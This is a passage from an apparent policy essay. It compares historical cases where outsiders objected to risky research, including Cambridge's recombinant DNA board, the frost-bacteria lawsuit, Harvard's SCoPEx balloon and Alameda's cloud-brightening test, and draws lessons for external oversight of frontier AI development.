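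Many people wanted the board to include supporters and opponents of the research, along with some neutral citizens. In a letter to the council that August, the city manager rejected this because he expected it to create antagonism (City of Cambridge, 1976). He chose lay residents instead, and they listened to scientists from both sides.

The board recommended that the research go ahead under the NIH guidelines with some extra conditions. The city adopted rules in February 1977, about seven months after the vote for a three-month pause. According to the National Library of Medicine, the rules required university safety committees to include laboratory technicians and required workers to get special safety training. The city also set up a permanent citizens' committee to oversee the work. *DNA Panel Hears Advice, Ponders Goals* (Dahl, 1977) reported that by the end of the year the committee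 was taking advice from members of the original board.

George Wald, a Nobel laureate who opposed the research, and Matthew Meselson, a biologist who supported it, both praised the board in The Harvard Crimson. Their agreement is good evidence that ordinary people can judge a technical dispute if they have time and hear both sides properly, but weaker evidence that the board reached the right answer. The feared epidemics never happened, but the extra precautions may have done little to prevent them.

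Harvard and MIT lost several months on some experiments and had to follow stricter rules afterwards. Biogen and many other biotechnology companies later opened laboratories in the city, so the rules didn't drive the field away. A known set of local rules may even have reassured the companies.

### A field test in California

The Foundation on Economic Trends, led by the activist Jeremy Rifkin, had no such local power. In 1983 NIH approved a University of California plan to spray potato plants with bacteria altered to reduce frost damage. The spraying would have been one of the first deliberate releases of a genetically engineered organism. The foundation sued under the environmental law used in *Calvert Cliffs*.

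A district court blocked the test in May 1984. According to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Heckler* (1985), the D.C. Circuit ruled the following February that NIH had not adequately considered whether the test needed a full environmental study. The court kept the ban on this experiment but lifted a wider ban on approvals of other releases. The university carried out the test in 1987.

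The foundation delayed one experiment by about three years and made the government examine such releases more carefully. It could do this because a federal agency had approved the experiment.

### Outside members on safety committees

Rules on genetic engineering also gave outsiders a permanent place inside research institutions. An institution that receives NIH money for recombinant DNA work must have a biosafety committee with at least five members. At least two of them must have no other connection with the institution and must represent the community's interest in health and the environment.

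An outside member can read proposals before an experiment starts and question the scientists directly. But the institution chooses the members, and two outsiders can't outvote the rest of a large committee. They may also lack the technical knowledge to notice a problem everyone else missed.

There is little good evidence on how often outside members change a committee's decision. *Mandate for Failure* (2004), a survey by the Sunshine Project, which campaigned against biological weapons, reported that some committees seldom met and others would not release useful minutes. The group was a critic of the laboratories, and poor records don't prove that committees were careless. But outside members can't have much influence on a committee that seldom meets, and their influence is hard to assess without useful minutes.

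### Harvard's balloon

Climate engineering would cool the planet deliberately, for instance by spreading reflective particles high in the atmosphere. Harvard's Stratospheric Controlled Perturbation Experiment (SCoPEx) was meant to study this by releasing a small amount of particles from a balloon. The university appointed an advisory committee to oversee the project, although no law required it.

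The team planned a first flight from Kiruna, in northern Sweden, for June 2021. It would have tested only the equipment, without releasing any particles. Kiruna lies in the homeland of the Saami, an Indigenous people of northern Europe. On 24 February the Saami Council and Swedish environmental groups wrote to the committee to reject the plan, and sent copies to the Swedish government and the Swedish Space Corporation, which was to launch the balloon. In the letter, Saami Council's *SCoPEx plans for test flights at the Swedish Space Corporation in Kiruna* (2021), they objected to the technology as well as the flight, so they had little reason to care that this flight would be harmless.

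At the end of March, the Swedish Space Corporation announced that it and Harvard had jointly decided to cancel the flight. The advisory committee postponed the project until 2022 to allow time to review its possible effects. David Keith, one of the Harvard scientists, said the team was considering moving the flight to the United States, as The Harvard Crimson reported, but it never took place there.

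The team told the committee in late 2023 that it intended to suspend the project, and the committee finished its work on 18 March 2024 (SCoPEx Advisory Committee, 2024). The letter probably caused the cancellation of the Swedish flight about five weeks later, but its part in the project's end is less clear. UC Santa Cruz, where one of the committee's chairs teaches, says Harvard cancelled SCoPEx "for a variety of reasons".

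The Saami Council had no veto, but its letter worked because the space corporation could refuse to launch and Harvard had little to gain from a dispute. The main drawback is that if governments ever seriously consider climate engineering, they will know less about its dangers than they might have.

### Alameda's lease

The city of Alameda, on San Francisco Bay, had the power to stop a climate engineering experiment. On 2 April 2024, University of Washington researchers began spraying tiny particles of sea salt from the deck of the USS *Hornet*, a retired aircraft carrier there, to learn whether a similar spray could brighten clouds and reflect more sunlight.

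Alameda had received no advance notice. About a month later it told the researchers to stop, citing possible health risks and a breach of its lease with the museum that runs the ship. Experts working for the city then found that the spray posed little or no danger, according to the Alameda Post's *Council Votes Unanimously to End Climate Experiment*. The council still voted unanimously in early June to end the experiment.

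In its *City statement regarding small-scale atmospheric studies* (2024), Alameda gave several reasons for stopping the tests, including the lack of notice, the researchers' failure to approach environmental regulators and the tests' closeness to young people. The council also wanted more analysis of the health effects. Councils have good reason to punish secrecy, since they can't check every project. But Alameda's own advisers thought the study safe, and the council could have let it resume under conditions, as Cambridge did.

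The city could evict the experiment because it owned the pier. It had no power over climate engineering itself, so it couldn't prevent the university from trying the same thing elsewhere.

### How the cases compare

The table compares each case with the five conditions for a credible objection. The entries are judgements, and another reader might disagree with some of them.

| Case | Information | Competence | Standing | Leverage | Protection | Result |
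|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor cooling hearings | Good, after leaks and a threatened lawsuit | Strong, with help from AEC staff | Parties to the hearing | Delay and publicity | Weak for AEC staff | Stricter rule; reactors continued |
| *Calvert Cliffs* | Public rules were enough | Mainly legal | Right to sue | Court order | No known problem | New reviews nationwide; plant opened |
| Shoreham | Good on roads and traffic | Good on evacuation | Role in emergency planning | Refusal to plan; state power to buy the plant | Strong | Plant closed |
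| Cambridge | Good, after hearings | Lay board taught by both sides | City government | Power to pass local law | Strong | Research resumed under conditions |
| *Heckler* | NIH's approval was public | Mainly legal | Right to sue | Court order | No known problem | Test delayed |
| SCoPEx | Flight plans were known | Good on Saami interests | Advisory committee | Pressure on the launch company | No known problem | Flight cancelled; project later ended |
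| Alameda | Late | City experts, whom the council overrode | City government | Lease | Strong | Experiment ended |

Some critics of AI companies argue that outsiders can warn but can't stop anything, which implies that information and expertise change little without a veto. The cases largely support this for individual projects. Shoreham, SCoPEx and the Alameda experiment ended after somebody withheld something they needed (evacuation planning, a launch and a place to work, respectively). Cohen's intervenors couldn't withhold anything, and they rarely changed a plant's design.

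The claim is too pessimistic about general rules. The Union of Concerned Scientists had no veto, but its questions helped produce a stricter standard for every reactor and added to the pressure on Congress to split the AEC. The group needed a forum where officials had to answer questions, and insiders willing to answer honestly. An AI objector who can't stop a training run might still change the rules for later ones.

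A veto is also less decisive than it looks. Suffolk County's refusal didn't prevent the NRC from licensing Shoreham, and the state had to offer LILCO billions of dollars in higher rates to close it. Harvard had little to lose by dropping its SCoPEx balloon experiment. In the earlier formula, the value of continuing was low for the balloon and enormous for the reactor, and a frontier training run is much more like the reactor.

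Information mattered most when outsiders were deciding whether to use their power to stop a project. Cambridge and Alameda both had that power. Cambridge spent months listening to experts and then let the research resume. Alameda ended the tests despite hearing that the spray was probably safe. Both decisions were legitimate, but Cambridge's process was more likely to distinguish a dangerous project from a harmless one.

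### Why AI may turn out differently

These cases are famous because outsiders made a difference, or at least drew attention. Most of the objections that failed are forgotten. Only Cohen's sample here includes ordinary cases, and outsiders won far less often in it. A fairer test would take every project of a certain type, such as all outdoor climate experiments, count how many faced an objection, and record what happened next.

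Nearly all the projects also depended on a particular site. LILCO couldn't move a finished reactor, and the Alameda researchers needed their ship. An AI developer can divide its work among several data centres and copy a finished model to another state within hours.

The objectors also had time. Shoreham stood idle for about five years, and the argument about the plant remained just as relevant throughout. An objector to an AI model would need a decision within something like Cambridge's seven months, and even that could be too long.

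Objectors got much of their access through public funding and licensing. The AEC had to announce each reactor application, and its civilian reactor work had been unclassified for years. NIH attached conditions to its grants. Frontier AI developers mostly use private money, keep their plans secret and need no licence to begin a training run, so nobody has to publish the kind of notice that Dan Ford found in 1971.

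Objectors to AI have one advantage over objectors to nuclear power, because a month's delay would cost an AI developer a much larger share of what a model could earn. Cohen estimated that a month's delay added less than 1 per cent to the cost of a reactor, which could then earn money for decades.
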